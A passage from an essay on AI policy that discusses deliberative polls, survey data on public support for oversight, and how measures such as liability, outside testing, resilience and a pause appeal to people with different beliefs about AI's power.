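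A more rigorous exercise in the United States dealt with a different subject. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. Control groups of 273 and 67 people make it possible to separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. But people can have firm views on whether a landlord should be allowed to use an algorithm to reject tenants without having any opinion on how capable frontier models will become.

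In an earlier report on a forum for Meta, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that deliberation had changed some opinions substantially. This gives some hope that discussion can change minds about AI, but it doesn't show that people moved towards insiders' views on capability. Nobody seems to have tested that directly. A deliberative poll could test it by letting half its participants work with a strong AI agent and asking everyone, before and after, what AI will be able to do by 2030.

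Even a clear result wouldn't satisfy Lafont, because if 40 people change their minds after four days of discussion, the millions who stayed at home still haven't heard the reasons. She also worries that some people would vote for a recommendation just because an assembly made it. If they raised its support from 65% to 80%, the public would look far more convinced than it was. She would rather use assemblies to start a public debate than to settle one. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, likewise thinks that a general commitment to deliberative democracy doesn't determine which AI questions suit an assembly.

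### Rules that a doubter could accept

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is needed. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home wanted government involvement at almost the same rate as everyone else (74% against 71%), and their preferences across the eight areas were nearly identical to the public's. But they were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. These results suggest that groups who see AI very differently agree on oversight but not on a slowdown, although experience of AI is not the same as a belief about its power.

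| Measure | A reason for someone who thinks AI is weak | What still depends on how powerful AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Officials learn about ordinary failures, such as data leaks | How much companies must report about unreleased models |
| Liability | Companies pay for the damage they do | What to do about damage too large to pay for |
| Outside testing | Buyers find out whether a product works as advertised | Whether a bad result should stop a release |
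| Resilience | Better defences also stop human criminals | How much to spend, and how soon |
| A pause | None, unless AI is harmful for other reasons | Nearly the whole case for it |

Liability is the most popular of these. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for companies among their top three answers. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing development for safety got 27%. Liability can be supported both by people who think AI is weak, because a harmless product will cost its maker little in damages, and by people who fear AI, because it gives companies a financial reason to be careful.

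Liability works badly for the largest dangers. If a company with assets *A* has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, its expected payment is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), because it can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, so even if it could turn all of that into cash, it would cover less than a fifth of $10 trillion in damage. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Liability therefore needs to be combined with testing or reporting, so that someone can act before the harm happens.

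Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on making every model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* also finds that plans for building and aligning AI are much more detailed than plans for preparing society to absorb it.

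Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and are not AI sceptics, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than AI's capability does. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their new work, Kapoor and colleagues also test whether AI can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced, but the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

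Kapoor and colleagues' resilience programme is easier to defend to doubters than a plan that assumes superintelligence is near. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is an AI or a human. But someone who expects systems that can defeat any human defence will think resilience fails when people need it most, and may regard money spent on it as a distraction. Kapoor and colleagues founded a research group to work on these questions, so they have an interest in calling the subject neglected.

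To justify a long pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence as a safety measure, a government has to persuade people that AI could soon become powerful enough to cause a disaster, and that less drastic rules wouldn't prevent it. Either measure would impose large, immediate costs to prevent a danger that has not yet appeared, and would probably require inspectors to monitor data centres. A government would have to make the same case for a power to block a model because of what it might do, although it would use that power on one model at a time.

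People who think AI is overhyped may be easier to persuade than people who expect it to be powerful and safe. The doubters expect few benefits from the next model, so they have little to lose from a pause, and some would welcome one because they dislike data centres or fear for their jobs. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer within a few years and thinks the risk of disaster is tiny has much more to lose, yet may agree with the most worried insiders about almost everything AI will be able to do.
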